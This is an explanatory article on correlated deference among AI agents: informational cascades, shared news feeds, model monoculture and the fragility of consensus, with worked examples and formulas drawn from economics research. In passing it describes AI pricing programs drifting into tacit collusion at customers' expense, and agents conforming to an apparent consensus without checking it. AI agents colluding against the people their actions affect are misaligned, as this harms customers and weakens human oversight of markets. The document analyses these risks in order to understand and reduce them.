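# Correlated deference among AI agents: cascades, fragility and safeguards

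## What correlated deference is

Correlated deference occurs when many AI agents give heavy weight to the same source, or to each other, so that their decisions move together. Suppose a thousand agents each advise a different client on investments, and all of them read the same financial news feed because it has the best record for accuracy. One morning the feed falsely reports that a large manufacturer cannot pay its debts, and within seconds every agent advises its client to sell the manufacturer's shares. Some of the agents have evidence against the report. One has a client who supplies parts to the manufacturer and was paid on time the day before, and another found plenty of cash in the manufacturer's latest accounts. They weigh this evidence but still follow the feed, because it is almost never wrong. Anyone who polls the advisers that morning will count a thousand opinions in favour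 of selling, all of which rest on a single report.

Financial regulators warned about versions of this case in 2026. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said trading agents could amplify price swings if they react in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). The same pattern can arise outside finance, since agents that choose suppliers or check facts for their users can also rely on a common source.

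### Agents and their private signals

An AI agent is a program that runs on a language model and takes decisions or actions for someone, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents by a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. An agent therefore gathers evidence as it works, and two agents with the same task may end up with different evidence. Agents also turn their conclusions into orders and purchases, sometimes before any person has looked at them.

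A private signal is evidence that one agent has and the others cannot see directly. The supplier's payment is a private signal, and so is the analysis of the accounts, even though the accounts themselves are public. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001), a survey of why investors imitate each other, counts the conclusions of an investor's own research as private information. It also counts an investor's view of how far to trust the facts, such as whether a government has doctored its statistics, even when all the facts are public. On that reading, an agent's doubt about the news feed is a private signal too, and on the morning of the false report it would be the most useful one to share. The other agents see at most what the doubting agent did, so if it sold despite its doubt, they cannot tell that it had any.

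### Three routes to the same outcome

Agents can reach the same decision by copying each other. Bikhchandani and Sharma illustrate this with a hundred investors who are considering an emerging market. Twenty think the investment worthwhile and eighty do not, so if they pooled their views they would stay out. But they decide one after another, without knowing how the rest are leaning. If the first few to decide are among the twenty, some of the eighty will take those purchases as a sign that the buyers know something, and buy as well. Their purchases persuade more of the doubters, until most of the hundred have invested. Language models may be especially prone to this. Reid and colleagues describe a "conformity bias", in which models whose training favours agreeable answers go along with an apparent consensus among other agents when they should check it.

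The thousand advisers, by contrast, need never see one another. They all rely on one outside source, such as a news feed, a credit rating or a software tool. Such a source can harm its users as a group even when it is more accurate than any one user's own evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of how people learn from others' choices, discusses a public announcement that is only slightly more accurate than each person's own evidence. Everyone sensibly follows it, starting with the first person to decide, so the whole group acts on a single signal. The group can then do worse than it would have done with no announcement, although a sufficiently accurate announcement still leaves it better off.

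Agents can also look at different evidence, from different sources, and still agree because they run on the same language model. Suppose the manufacturer has merely postponed a bond sale, and some agents learn this from an official filing, some from a newspaper and some from a client's email. If their shared model tends to treat any postponement as a sign of distress, they will all recommend selling. This condition is called model monoculture, in which many agents run on the same model or on models that make the same errors. Changing providers may therefore not help. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasters who consult AI, argues that switching restores no diversity if all the available models share the same biases. A company also cannot solve the problem alone. It can choose the models behind its own agents, but as Reid and colleagues observe, it usually cannot control or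 see which models everyone else's agents use.

In practice the routes mix. Nine hundred agents might sell because of the feed and another hundred because they saw the nine hundred selling, but the result looks the same from outside. Bikhchandani and Sharma distinguish "intentional" herding, where investors copy others, from "spurious" herding, where investors with the same information independently reach the same decision, and they warn that it may be impossible to tell the two apart in market data. They also call spurious herding efficient. That is fair for their example, in which a real rise in interest rates makes shares less attractive to everybody, but not when the shared information is a false report.

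Distinguishing the routes is still useful because closing one leaves the others open. Hiding the agents' decisions from each other stops the copying, but agents with a common feed still depend on it. Adding a second feed doesn't change the fact that they share a model.

### Cascades, herds, shared errors and collusion

Several related terms describe agents that act alike, and writers do not always use them consistently. Herding means following the majority of earlier decisions, whether or not this is the best use of the evidence. An informational cascade is a narrower case, a run of decisions in which each agent ignores its private signal and follows the earlier decisions. The two differ in how much an onlooker can learn from the next decision. In a herd that is not a cascade, agents still weigh their own evidence and would break away if it were strong enough, so each agent that stays adds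 a little support for the majority view. In a cascade, each agent would make the same choice whatever its private signal, so its decision gives an onlooker no new information. *Quickest Time Herding and Detection for Optimal Social Learning* (2010) states that a cascade implies a herd but not the reverse, because beliefs can keep changing while actions stay the same.

Agents in a cascade can be acting rationally, since Bikhchandani and colleagues define a cascade as a situation in which an agent's best choice is to ignore its private signal. In the cascade model, a few early decisions can bring this about. Their definition also covers the public announcement described above, because people there set aside their own evidence too. Under the narrower meaning, which requires agents to be following earlier decisions, the thousand advisers are not in a cascade.

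The advisers are in a shared error, meaning they are all wrong in the same way for the same reason. This could have happened even if they had decided at the same moment without seeing one another's answers, which makes cascades among AI agents hard to detect. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) proposes a practical test, under which a cascade is present when the positions of earlier agents predict the final decision better than the evidence in the case does. The test is reasonable for agents that think differently, but it can raise a false alarm for agents that share a model, because the first agent's answer would predict the tenth agent's answer even if the tenth had never seen it.

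Collusion differs from correlated deference in that the parties gain from acting together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes it as secretive cooperation between parties at the expense of others. The paper makes the usual distinction between explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, where they do not, and adds that it may be hard to speak of intent at all with AI systems. Tacit collusion is the kind most easily confused with correlated deference, since in both cases agents act in step without exchanging a message. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how tacit collusion might develop among sellers of energy. One seller's pricing program tries a higher price, a rival's program follows, both sellers earn more, and each program treats the other's response as evidence that the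 higher price is profitable. Their customers bear the cost. The thousand advisers, by contrast, gain nothing from their agreement. Their own clients sell at a poor price, and each client would have done better if the others had held on.

The advisers' messages would therefore contain no evidence of a plot. Hammond and colleagues note in a footnote that a common cause is enough to make decisions correlate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that very large-scale AI failures do not always require deliberate coordination, because systems that share models, data or instructions may make correlated errors.

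### Why one agent defers and the group pays

Deference is usually more reasonable than its reputation suggests. Other people and agents often know things that an adviser doesn't, and an adviser that refused to learn from them would serve its client badly. Suppose that the feed in the example is right on 95 mornings out of 100, and an agent's own evidence is right on 70. If the agent has to choose between them, it should choose the feed because that serves its client better.

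If each of the thousand agents had a separate feed of the same quality, and the feeds made mistakes independently, about 50 clients would get bad advice on a typical morning. When all the agents share one feed, nobody gets bad advice on 95 mornings out of 100, and all thousand clients get it on the other five. The average client fares equally well either way, so no client has a reason to pay for a different feed. No agent is doing its job badly either, but sharing a feed exposes all the clients to bad advice on the same morning, which would almost never happen with separate feeds.

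The group also wastes what its members know. On a yes-or-no question, a thousand independent pieces of evidence that are each right 70% of the time would together give the correct answer almost every time, which is better than the feed can do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* starts from this familiar principle that independent errors tend to cancel when someone combines many estimates, and correlated errors do not. But the agents never pool their evidence, because each has only its own piece and sees only the others' decisions. An agent that acted on its own evidence would help later agents but serve its own client less well. Each agent instead makes the choice that is best for itself, ignoring what later agents could have learned from a different one, which Bikhchandani and colleagues call an information externality.

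Some of the harm falls on people who treat the agents' agreement as independent confirmation. A client who pays for a second opinion may get the first one again. A group's effective number of independent opinions is the number of fully independent agents whose average would vary as much as the group's does. In a group of a thousand correlated agents, that number can be close to one.

### Wrong answers and moved prices

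So far, the manufacturer can still pay its debts. A thousand agents have wrongly concluded that it cannot, and the harm comes from people acting on that conclusion. When agents judge something their judgement does not affect, such as the date of a treaty or the safety record of a car, the group can believe something false for a long time, but the fact does not change and anyone can still check it. Self-correction, the return of collective choices towards what independent judgement would have chosen, at least has a fixed target in these cases.

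Shares are different, because selling them lowers their price. Once the thousand clients sell, an agent that checks the market for a second source of evidence finds a falling price, which seems to confirm the report. Darius and colleagues describe the same loop with rising prices, again in energy trading. A favourable forecast produces a signal to buy, trading programs buy, and the price edges up. Other programs, which follow price trends, then buy too. The trade press reports the rise, which strengthens the original signal. When prices are falling and programs trade at machine speed, such a loop can contribute to a flash crash, a very fast fall in price that is caused by trading rather than by news about value and largely reverses soon after.

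Good private evidence offers limited protection here. The agent whose client received the supplier's payment may be quite sure that the manufacturer is solvent and still do best by selling early if it expects the others to sell. With banks, the loop can even make a false belief true, since a sound bank may fail if enough depositors withdraw at once. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* reported a warning on this point from Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, in November 2026. Barr also raised the case of traders who rely on a small group of models with overlapping training data.

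Joint action can do harm even when no agent has made a mistake. Reid and colleagues imagine a market such as energy retail, with a few main sellers and a large population of agents that shop on behalf of households. One seller cuts its price slightly, and the agents all switch their users to it at once. The seller raises its price in response to the surge, so the agents move together to the next cheapest seller, which does the same. Each agent has read the prices correctly and done what its user asked, so more accurate price data would not stop the cycle.

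## The theory of informational cascades

The formal theory of copying began with two independent economics papers from 1992. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, both studied people who decide one after another and can see what earlier people chose but not what evidence they had. People in these models imitate only because other people's choices carry information, not because they enjoy conforming or profit from making the same choice as everyone else. Both papers showed that such a group can settle on the wrong choice even when its members together hold more than enough evidence to find the right one.

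Banerjee's opening example has a hundred people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. General opinion favours A by 51% to 49%. Each person has also had a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's tip for B cancels the first person's tip for A, which leaves only the slight general preference, so she goes to A too. She would have gone there whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem she did. All hundred people end up at A. If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have known of two tips for B, counting her own, and one for A. She would have chosen B, and so would everyone after her.

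Banerjee's full model has a continuous range of options, and only the right one gives any reward. Each person has a tip with probability α, and a tip is right with probability β. Wrong tips are scattered at random across the options. People without a tip copy somebody. Once two people have picked the same option, the next person takes the second choice as partial confirmation of the first and joins them, unless her own tip matches an option someone has already picked. The chance that nobody ever picks the right option, however large the crowd, is (1 − α)(1 − β) / (1 − α(1 − β)). If half the people have tips and one tip in five is right, the chance is two thirds. If the same people had chosen without seeing each other's choices, about a tenth of a large crowd would have picked the right option, and it would have stood out because two wrong tips never point to the same option.

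The result depends on what people do when they are indifferent between options. Banerjee chose three tie-breaking rules that he expected to minimize herding. Morone (2008), in *Simple model of herd behaviour, a comment*, calls these rules the model's weakness but finds that removing them does not dramatically change the overall probability of herding.

### Two approvals start a cascade

The model of Bikhchandani and colleagues is easier to work through by hand. Suppose AI agents, each buying for a different company, decide in turn whether to approve a new supplier, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Approving a good supplier is worth 1, approving a bad one is worth 0, and approval costs 1/2. An agent should therefore approve if it puts the chance of a good supplier above one half, and it tosses a coin if it puts the chance at exactly one half. Each agent tests a sample part. The test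 gives the right answer with probability q = 0.7, and the tests err independently. Each agent can see all earlier decisions but no earlier test results.

The first agent has only its own test. If the part passes, the chance that the supplier is good is 70%, and the agent approves. If the part fails, the agent rejects. Either way, its decision reveals the test result.

The second agent can therefore count two tests. Suppose the first agent approved. If the second agent's part also passes, it approves. If the part fails, the two results cancel out and the agent tosses a coin.

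The third agent sees two approvals. It can infer that the first agent's test was a pass, and that the second agent's was either a pass or a fail followed by a coin flip that favoured approval. Two approvals occur with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595 if the supplier is good and 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195 if it is bad. The chance that the supplier is good is therefore 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195), or 75.3%. If the third agent's own part then fails, the chance drops to 56.7%, which is still above one half, so the agent approves anyway. Since it would also have approved after a pass, its test no longer affects its decision, and a cascade has begun.

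The fourth agent sees three approvals, but it can work out that the third agent would have approved whatever its test showed. That leaves the fourth agent with the same information as the third, so it also approves whatever its own test shows, and so does every agent after it. Two opening rejections start a cascade of rejections in the same way. If the first two agents disagree, their tests must have disagreed too, and the third agent decides as if it were the first.

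### How often the crowd is right

After two agents, the group is in a correct cascade with probability 59.5% and in a wrong one with probability 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases the two have disagreed, and the next pair starts again with the same odds. Splits cannot go on for long, and the chance that ten agents pass without a cascade is 0.21 to the fifth power, about one in 2,400. The chance that the eventual cascade is correct is therefore 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195). For any accuracy q, it is

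q(1 + q) / (2(1 − q + q²)).

With q = 0.7 this gives 75.3%, which is also the third agent's belief after seeing two approvals. An onlooker who understands the process should be 75.3% confident after two approvals and should remain at 75.3% even after two thousand.

A simple majority vote of 101 agents that each follow their own test, with no sight of the others, is right more than 99.99% of the time. It fails about once in 77,000 votes, while the cascade fails about once in four. In fact a cascade of any length does worse than a vote of three independent agents:

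| Accuracy of each agent's own evidence | Eventual cascade is right | Majority of three independent agents is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63.2% | 64.8% |
| 70% | 75.3% | 78.4% |
| 80% | 85.7% | 89.6% |
| 90% | 94.0% | 97.2% |

The loss arises because agents see earlier agents' actions but not their private signals. Bikhchandani and colleagues' 2021 survey compares this model with one in which everyone can also see the earlier signals. There, evidence accumulates and late agents almost surely choose correctly. When agents see only actions, they capture less than half of the possible gain over deciding alone, at any level of signal accuracy. AI agents that pass along their test results are therefore much better placed than those that pass along only their verdicts, provided that later agents read the results.

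How undecided agents break ties also matters. If they followed their own tests instead of flipping a coin, two matching decisions would always reflect two matching tests, and the cascade would be right 84.5% of the time. According to the 2021 survey, slight overconfidence helps later agents in a similar way, because an agent that overrates its own evidence will act on it when it should be indifferent.

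A group can also do worse when its most accurate member decides first. If the first agent's test is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, all the rest defer to the first agent, as they would to a slightly more accurate public announcement, and the group is right 71% of the time instead of 75.3%. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that it may be best for the least accurate to decide first, though they doubt that such an order would arise by itself. Some courts have imposed one, including the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, where judges voted in inverse order of seniority so that the junior judges could not follow the senior ones.

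### Why a cascade breaks easily

In the worked example, all the evidence behind a thousand approvals comes from the agents who decided before the cascade began, who number between two and three on average. The amount of new evidence needed to disturb the cascade therefore stays the same however long it lasts.

Suppose that after the thousandth approval a trade magazine publishes its own test of the supplier's parts, and the parts fail. If they also fail an agent's own test, the agent will reject them as long as the magazine's test is right more than 56.7% of the time, because the two failures then outweigh the thin evidence behind the cascade. The magazine can therefore be much less reliable than any single agent and still make the agents consult their own tests again. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove more generally that public information weaker than one individual's private signal can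 break a long-lasting cascade.

After a cascade breaks, the group may return to it or reverse. If the magazine's test is as accurate as the agents' own, a single approval afterwards restores the old cascade, while two rejections in a row start the opposite one. The bad review ends in a reversal about 62% of the time when the supplier is bad, and about 11% of the time when the supplier is good and the review is mistaken. Fragility therefore helps the group on balance, and repeated disclosures help a lot. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that, when signals are right 75% of the time, the chance that the thousandth person is in a correct cascade rises from 81% with no public information to 86% with an average of one release per thousand people, and to 98% with ten.

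The mere possibility that the facts have changed can be enough to overturn a cascade. In an example from the 2021 survey, a long cascade is under way when, just before the 101st decision, there is a one in ten chance that the facts are redrawn, and so a one in twenty chance that the right answer changes. The 101st agent goes back to using its own evidence, and the group's behaviour then reverses more than 9% of the time, nearly twice as often as the right answer changes.

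Bikhchandani and colleagues offer a village in New Mexico as a real example of a wrong cascade that reversed. In the village, 84 growers could plant a new hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. Adoption rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% by 1949 because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. This may be a case of a reversed cascade, but the villagers had also eaten the corn by then, and people who learn from experience would change their minds without any cascade.

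Other kinds of conformity lack this weakness. When people conform to avoid punishment, or because a product becomes more useful as more people own it, each new follower makes the pattern harder to break. The same would be true of AI agents that all use one data format because the others do. For agents that merely infer quality from each other's choices, the theory predicts abrupt reversals, and a long run of agreement does not make them less likely.

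### Evidence strong enough to overturn a crowd

The supplier test can never be more than 70% convincing, so modest agreement outweighs it. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, found that the outcome with other kinds of evidence depends on whether private signals have a maximum strength.

Suppose that each test returns a score between 0 and 1. In one version, the highest possible score raises the chance of a good supplier only to 75%, and the lowest reduces it only to 25%. Once earlier decisions have made the agents more than 75% sure, no score can change anyone's mind. In another version, the chance of a good supplier equals the score, so a score of 0.999 is almost conclusive. Economists call signals of this second kind unbounded. However strong the agreement so far, the next agent might get a score extreme enough to make it disagree. If it goes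 along with the others, that is weak evidence that it had no such score. Every decision therefore adds a little information, and the group eventually settles on the right choice.

Even when agents eventually learn the truth, it can take them a long time. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that very slow learning may look the same as no learning, and that nobody can tell from data whether extremely strong signals are rare or do not exist. They add that if private evidence costs even a little to obtain, agents eventually stop obtaining it, and learning ends whether or not the signals are bounded.

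That last point matters for AI agents, because every search or test uses computing time. In a deployment, the equivalent of unbounded signals is access to near-conclusive evidence, such as permission to run software before recommending it or to look up a payment in the bank's records. Access will not help if the agent skips the check whenever enough other agents agree, and an instruction to save money could easily lead it to do that.

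Smith and Sørensen also found that learning can fail in a different way when agents want different things. Suppose some purchasing agents want the most durable part and others the cheapest, and test results push the two groups in opposite directions. An approval could then follow from opposite test results, depending on which kind of buyer made it. Beliefs can settle where, in Smith and Sørensen's words, "history offers no decisive lessons for anyone", while each group continues to split between the two choices. Agents with varied goals will therefore look less like a herd, but they may not learn any more from each other.

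### Graded decisions

Much of the trouble arises because approving or rejecting is a crude way to express a belief. An agent that is 57% sure and an agent that is 99% sure both approve. If each agent instead announced its exact estimate, the next could work out what the previous agent's test had shown, add its own result and announce a new estimate, so no evidence would be lost. Banerjee argues that herding in investment is less likely if people can vary the size of their stake with the strength of their evidence, though he adds that there are often practical obstacles, such as machines that come in only a few sizes.

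Giving agents a few more options does not always make their choices more accurate. In an example from the 2021 survey, the truth is 0 or 1, agents choose among evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1, and larger errors are penalized disproportionately. If signals are right 70% of the time and the only options are 0 and 1, the first agent follows its signal. If one half is also an option, the first agent picks it whatever its signal, to avoid a large error. Its choice then reveals nothing, so every later agent picks one half too. The root-mean-square error of the final choice is about 0.39 with two options, 0.5 with three, and below 0.2 with five. When signals are right only 51% of the time, even 49 options do no better than three.

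Offering finely graded choices also fails to prevent herding when a near miss is worth nothing. In Banerjee's model, people can choose from a continuous range of options, but they still herd because only the exactly right one earns a reward, so they have no reason to move slightly away from someone else's choice.

The corresponding feature of an agent deployment is the form in which agents see each other's conclusions. Agents that publish probabilities, or trade in amounts proportional to their confidence, reveal more than agents that publish only "buy" or "sell". The middle-option result suggests that adding "hold" can fail as a compromise, because cautious agents may all choose it and reveal nothing to each other.

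### Prices that move

The cost of approving the supplier stayed at 1/2 however many agents approved. In a share market, popularity raises the price, which changes the reasoning. *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) studies a market in which traders deal with a market maker, a dealer who quotes prices and updates them after each trade.

Suppose that the agents trade shares in the supplier, which will be worth 1 if the supplier is good and 0 if it is bad. The market maker always sets the price equal to the probability, inferred from past trades, that the supplier is good. The price begins at 0.50. An agent whose test passes values the share at 0.70 and buys, and the price moves to 0.70. If the next agent's test fails, the two results cancel and it values the share at 0.50. With the fixed cost it would have tossed a coin, but now it sells,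 because the share costs 0.70. After any number of trades, the price already reflects everything that past trades reveal, so only an agent's own test can give it a reason to buy or sell.

The argument requires the market maker to know as much as the traders about everything except the tests. It fails when traders know that something has happened and the market maker does not. Suppose the agents know there has been news about the supplier and disagree only about whether it is good or bad. The market maker thinks there is a 90% chance that there has been no news, in which case the share is worth 0.50 and trades are random. Two purchases in a row would convince the agents that the news is probably good, but the market maker attributes them mostly to chance and raises the price only to about 0.54. A third agent with a failed test still values the share at 0.70, so it buys against its own evidence.

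Avery and Zemsky found that herding of this kind need not distort prices much, since the market discounts trades that may be imitation. Serious mispricing can occur when it is also uncertain how good the traders' information is. Chari and Kehoe (2002) argue in *On the Robustness of Herds* that although moving prices and graded investments remove herds in models where traders act in a fixed order, herds can return once traders can choose when to act.

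For AI agents, this protection depends on whether their choices move a price. Agents that pick suppliers from a fixed price list, or choose among free software packages, don't have it. Agents that trade shares have some, but it is weakest in the minutes after an event that they have detected and the market maker has not. The protection also works only against copying. If the agents' tests share a fault, the price will incorporate that fault.

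### Who observes whom

In the models so far, every agent sees every earlier decision, which is seldom true of people or software. Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (*Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, 2008) let each agent see only some of its predecessors. They call a finite group "excessively influential" if infinitely many agents each have at least some fixed, positive chance of observing only its members. Learning then fails, even with unbounded signals, because a finite group can pass on only a finite amount of evidence. If no such group exists and signals are unbounded, the agents almost always choose correctly in the long run.

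This condition is easier to meet than it may sound. A few prominent agents that everyone observes do no lasting harm as long as the others also see some recent decisions by less prominent agents, though learning may be slower. A deployment would violate the condition if its agents consulted only a fixed list of ten top-rated advisers. It would satisfy the condition if each agent also saw the decisions of a few recently active agents.

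With bounded signals, such as the 70% test, wide observation is usually not enough for a group to learn the truth. But Acemoglu and colleagues found an exception that requires very little independence. Suppose each agent has a small random chance of deciding without seeing anyone else's decision, and this chance shrinks as the sequence grows, but slowly enough that isolated agents never stop appearing. If the nth agent's chance is one in n, only about seven of the first thousand agents decide alone, and about fourteen of the first million, yet in the limit the group learns the truth. Isolated agents keep bringing in fresh evidence, and they are too rare for their mistakes to affect average accuracy. However, learning is slow, because fourteen extra tests in a million decisions add little evidence, and later agents cannot be sure which decisions were independent.

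Banerjee had reached a similar conclusion by a cruder method. In his model, a large group can do better if the first several people choose without seeing each other's choices, and everyone after them sees all the choices. The first people lose the benefit of imitation, but those who follow get a set of independent opinions. The equivalent for AI agents would be to withhold the shared record of decisions from the first batch, or from a few agents chosen at random throughout.

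### Agents that forget the copying

All the agents in these models perform the difficult task of working out which earlier decisions reflected evidence and which were imitation, and they give the imitations no weight. The fourth agent in the supplier example, for instance, counted only two of the three earlier approvals as evidence. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, asked what happens if agents instead treat every earlier choice as if it reflected only the private evidence of the agent who made it.

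An agent that sees ten approvals and mistakes them for ten independent passes will put the odds of a good supplier above 4,700 to 1, when the true odds are about 3 to 1. This error makes the cascade no longer fragile. An agent that reasons correctly will reject the supplier if its own test fails and it also sees a bad review from a source that is right 57% of the time. After the same failed test, the naive agent would reject the supplier only if the review were right more than 99.95% of the time. The theory's prediction of sudden reversals therefore depends on agents knowing how little evidence is behind their agreement.

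Naive agents also go wrong in conditions where careful ones do not. Suppose agents announce exact estimates, so no evidence is hidden. The second agent combines its own evidence with the first agent's. The third adds both earlier estimates to its own evidence, so it counts the first agent's evidence twice. The fourth counts it four times, and the tenth 256 times. The first agent's evidence comes to dominate later estimates, and the group grows ever more certain of what it suggests. Eyster and Rabin showed that such agents can become fully confident of something false even where rational agents never would, and that seeing others' choices can leave them worse off on average than relying on their own evidence alone.

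This error gets worse when agents can see more of the earlier estimates. If each agent saw only the estimate of the one just before it, it would add its own evidence to a running total and count everything once, without having to understand the process. Prominent agents also become more dangerous. In earlier work on agents who follow rules of thumb, a small group that everybody observes, known as a "royal family", prevents learning. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast this with their own result, in which agents avoid this problem because they recognise whose opinions reach them by many paths and give those opinions less weight.

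An AI agent is in the naive position when it receives only a tally, such as a message that 37 of 40 agents recommend a supplier. It cannot tell whether the 37 ran tests or read an earlier version of the tally. A record of what each agent had seen before it decided would show this, but the receiving agent would still have to use the record to discount copied recommendations.

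## Shared sources and shared models

Like the thousand advisers, agents that share a source or a model can fail together without ever seeing one another's decisions.

### A source better than any agent

Suppose 1,001 agents must each decide whether a software package is safe to install. Safe and unsafe packages are equally common. Each agent runs its own test, which is right 60% of the time, and the tests' errors are independent. The agents can also check a rating service that is right 90% of the time.

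Following the service raises an agent's accuracy from 60% to 90%. The agent should follow it even when its own test disagrees, because odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the rating outweigh odds of 1.5 to 1 against it, and the rating is still right with a probability of about 86%. So every agent follows the service, and one time in ten all 1,001 are wrong. If they had ignored the service and taken a majority vote on their own tests, the vote would have been wrong about once in 12 billion cases. A vote of about forty agents would have been as accurate as the service.

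Together, the agents have the evidence to catch a wrong rating. About 600 of them have a test result that contradicts the rating if it is wrong, compared with only about 400 if it is right, so anyone who could count the contradicting results would know almost at once whether to trust it. But the agents report only their final answers, which are unanimous either way.

The vote can fail even if most agents ignore the service. Suppose some agents follow the rating and the rest vote according to their own tests. When the rating is wrong and 100 agents follow it, the majority is still right more than 99% of the time. With 250 followers, it is almost never right. The threshold is one sixth of the group, because if 60% of the remaining five sixths vote correctly, they make up exactly half of all the votes.

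### Counting independent opinions

Most groups fall somewhere between full independence and full agreement, and the effective number of independent opinions measures where. Suppose N agents each make an estimate, the errors have variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one agent's error gives no clue to another's, and a correlation of 1 means that the errors always move together. The variance of the group's average combines N variances and N(N − 1) covariances:

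Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The average of M independent agents has variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective number:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

N_eff equals N when there is no correlation, but with any positive correlation ρ, it approaches and never exceeds 1/ρ as the group grows.

| Average correlation | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
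|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice in any pair of agents, but with it, a group of any size provides no more information than ten independent opinions.

The formula measures how much the group's average varies, so it doesn't capture constant errors. If every agent overestimates every price by 5%, the average will also be 5% too high, even if the agents' remaining errors are uncorrelated.

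### Averaging with a trusted source

Some agents publish estimates and revise them after reading everyone else's. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a rule for this. In each round, every agent replaces its estimate with a weighted average of all the estimates from the round before. Each agent's weights represent trust and add up to 1. If T is the table of weights and p(t) is the list of estimates after t rounds, then p(t) = T p(t − 1).

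The estimates converge on a consensus if every agent's estimate can reach every other agent, directly or through others, and the agents do not merely swap estimates back and forth. The consensus is a weighted average of the starting estimates. An agent's weight, known as its influence, depends on how much other agents trust it and how influential those agents are.

In 2010, Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson showed when a growing group of agents that repeatedly average their neighbours' estimates will converge on the truth. If the starting estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the consensus becomes accurate if and only if the largest influence of any single agent shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

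A popular source can easily break this condition. Suppose the agents now estimate the percentage of packages that are unsafe. Each agent gives the rating service a weight of 10% and spreads the other 90% evenly over all the agents. The service gives its own estimate a weight of 90% and the agents' average 10%. If S is the service's influence, then S = 0.9S + 0.1(1 − S), so S is one half. This result doesn't depend on the number of agents, so a service that starts 10 percentage points too high raises the consensus by about 5 points in a group of any size.

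If the service ignores the agents, its influence grows every round. It accounts for 65% of the agents' estimates after ten rounds and more than 99% after fifty, although no agent gives it a weight above 10%. Even a service that replaced its own estimate with the agents' average every round would keep about 9% of the influence. The agents would meet Golub and Jackson's condition only if they trusted the service less and less as their number grew.

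The condition also assumes that the errors in the starting estimates are independent. Agents that run on the same model may share errors before they exchange any messages, in which case spreading influence equally does not remove the shared error.

### When a better algorithm lowers total welfare

Each user of a shared source or model may have good reason to choose it. In a 2021 analysis of hiring, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that several decision-makers can each gain by adopting the same, more accurate algorithm and still end up worse off as a group.

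Suppose two companies each want to hire one of the same three applicants. One applicant is excellent and worth 1, and the other two are worth 0. A coin toss decides which company chooses first. Each company can use either its own recruiters or a software program that is available to both. A company's recruiters rank the excellent applicant first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The two companies' recruiters make their rankings independently. The software ranks the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%, and gives both companies the same ranking if they both use it. The table gives a company's chance of hiring the excellent applicant.

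| | The other company uses recruiters | The other company uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| This company uses recruiters | 41.25% | 38% |
| This company uses the software | 47.5% | 40% |

The software is the better choice for each company whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40% chance of hiring the excellent applicant, down from 41.25% when both used recruiters. The chance falls because the second company no longer assesses the applicants independently. When the first company has missed the excellent applicant, the second finds that person 65% of the time with its own recruiters, but only 50% of the time if it reads further down the same software-ranked list.

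The result depends on the software being only somewhat better. If it ranked the excellent applicant first or second 85% of the time instead of 80%, both companies would gain from sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that monoculture can lower welfare, but not that it usually does.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested such predictions in simulated job markets with real CVs and job descriptions. When language models ranked the applicants, firms did worst if they all used the same model, because the applicants whom people had rated highest were then less likely to find a job. Firms did best when they used the newest models from several companies. Those models made more similar errors than models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

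Applicants' results were mixed too. Under a single model, those who found jobs got ones they liked better, because the few applicants it ranked highest received several offers and could choose. But similar models also left more applicants without interviews. Even when 20 firms used 20 different models and each interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been independent. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been poor candidates for any firm.

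### How often models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues also measured how often models make the same mistakes. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another set of 349 models, tested on questions that mostly had more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

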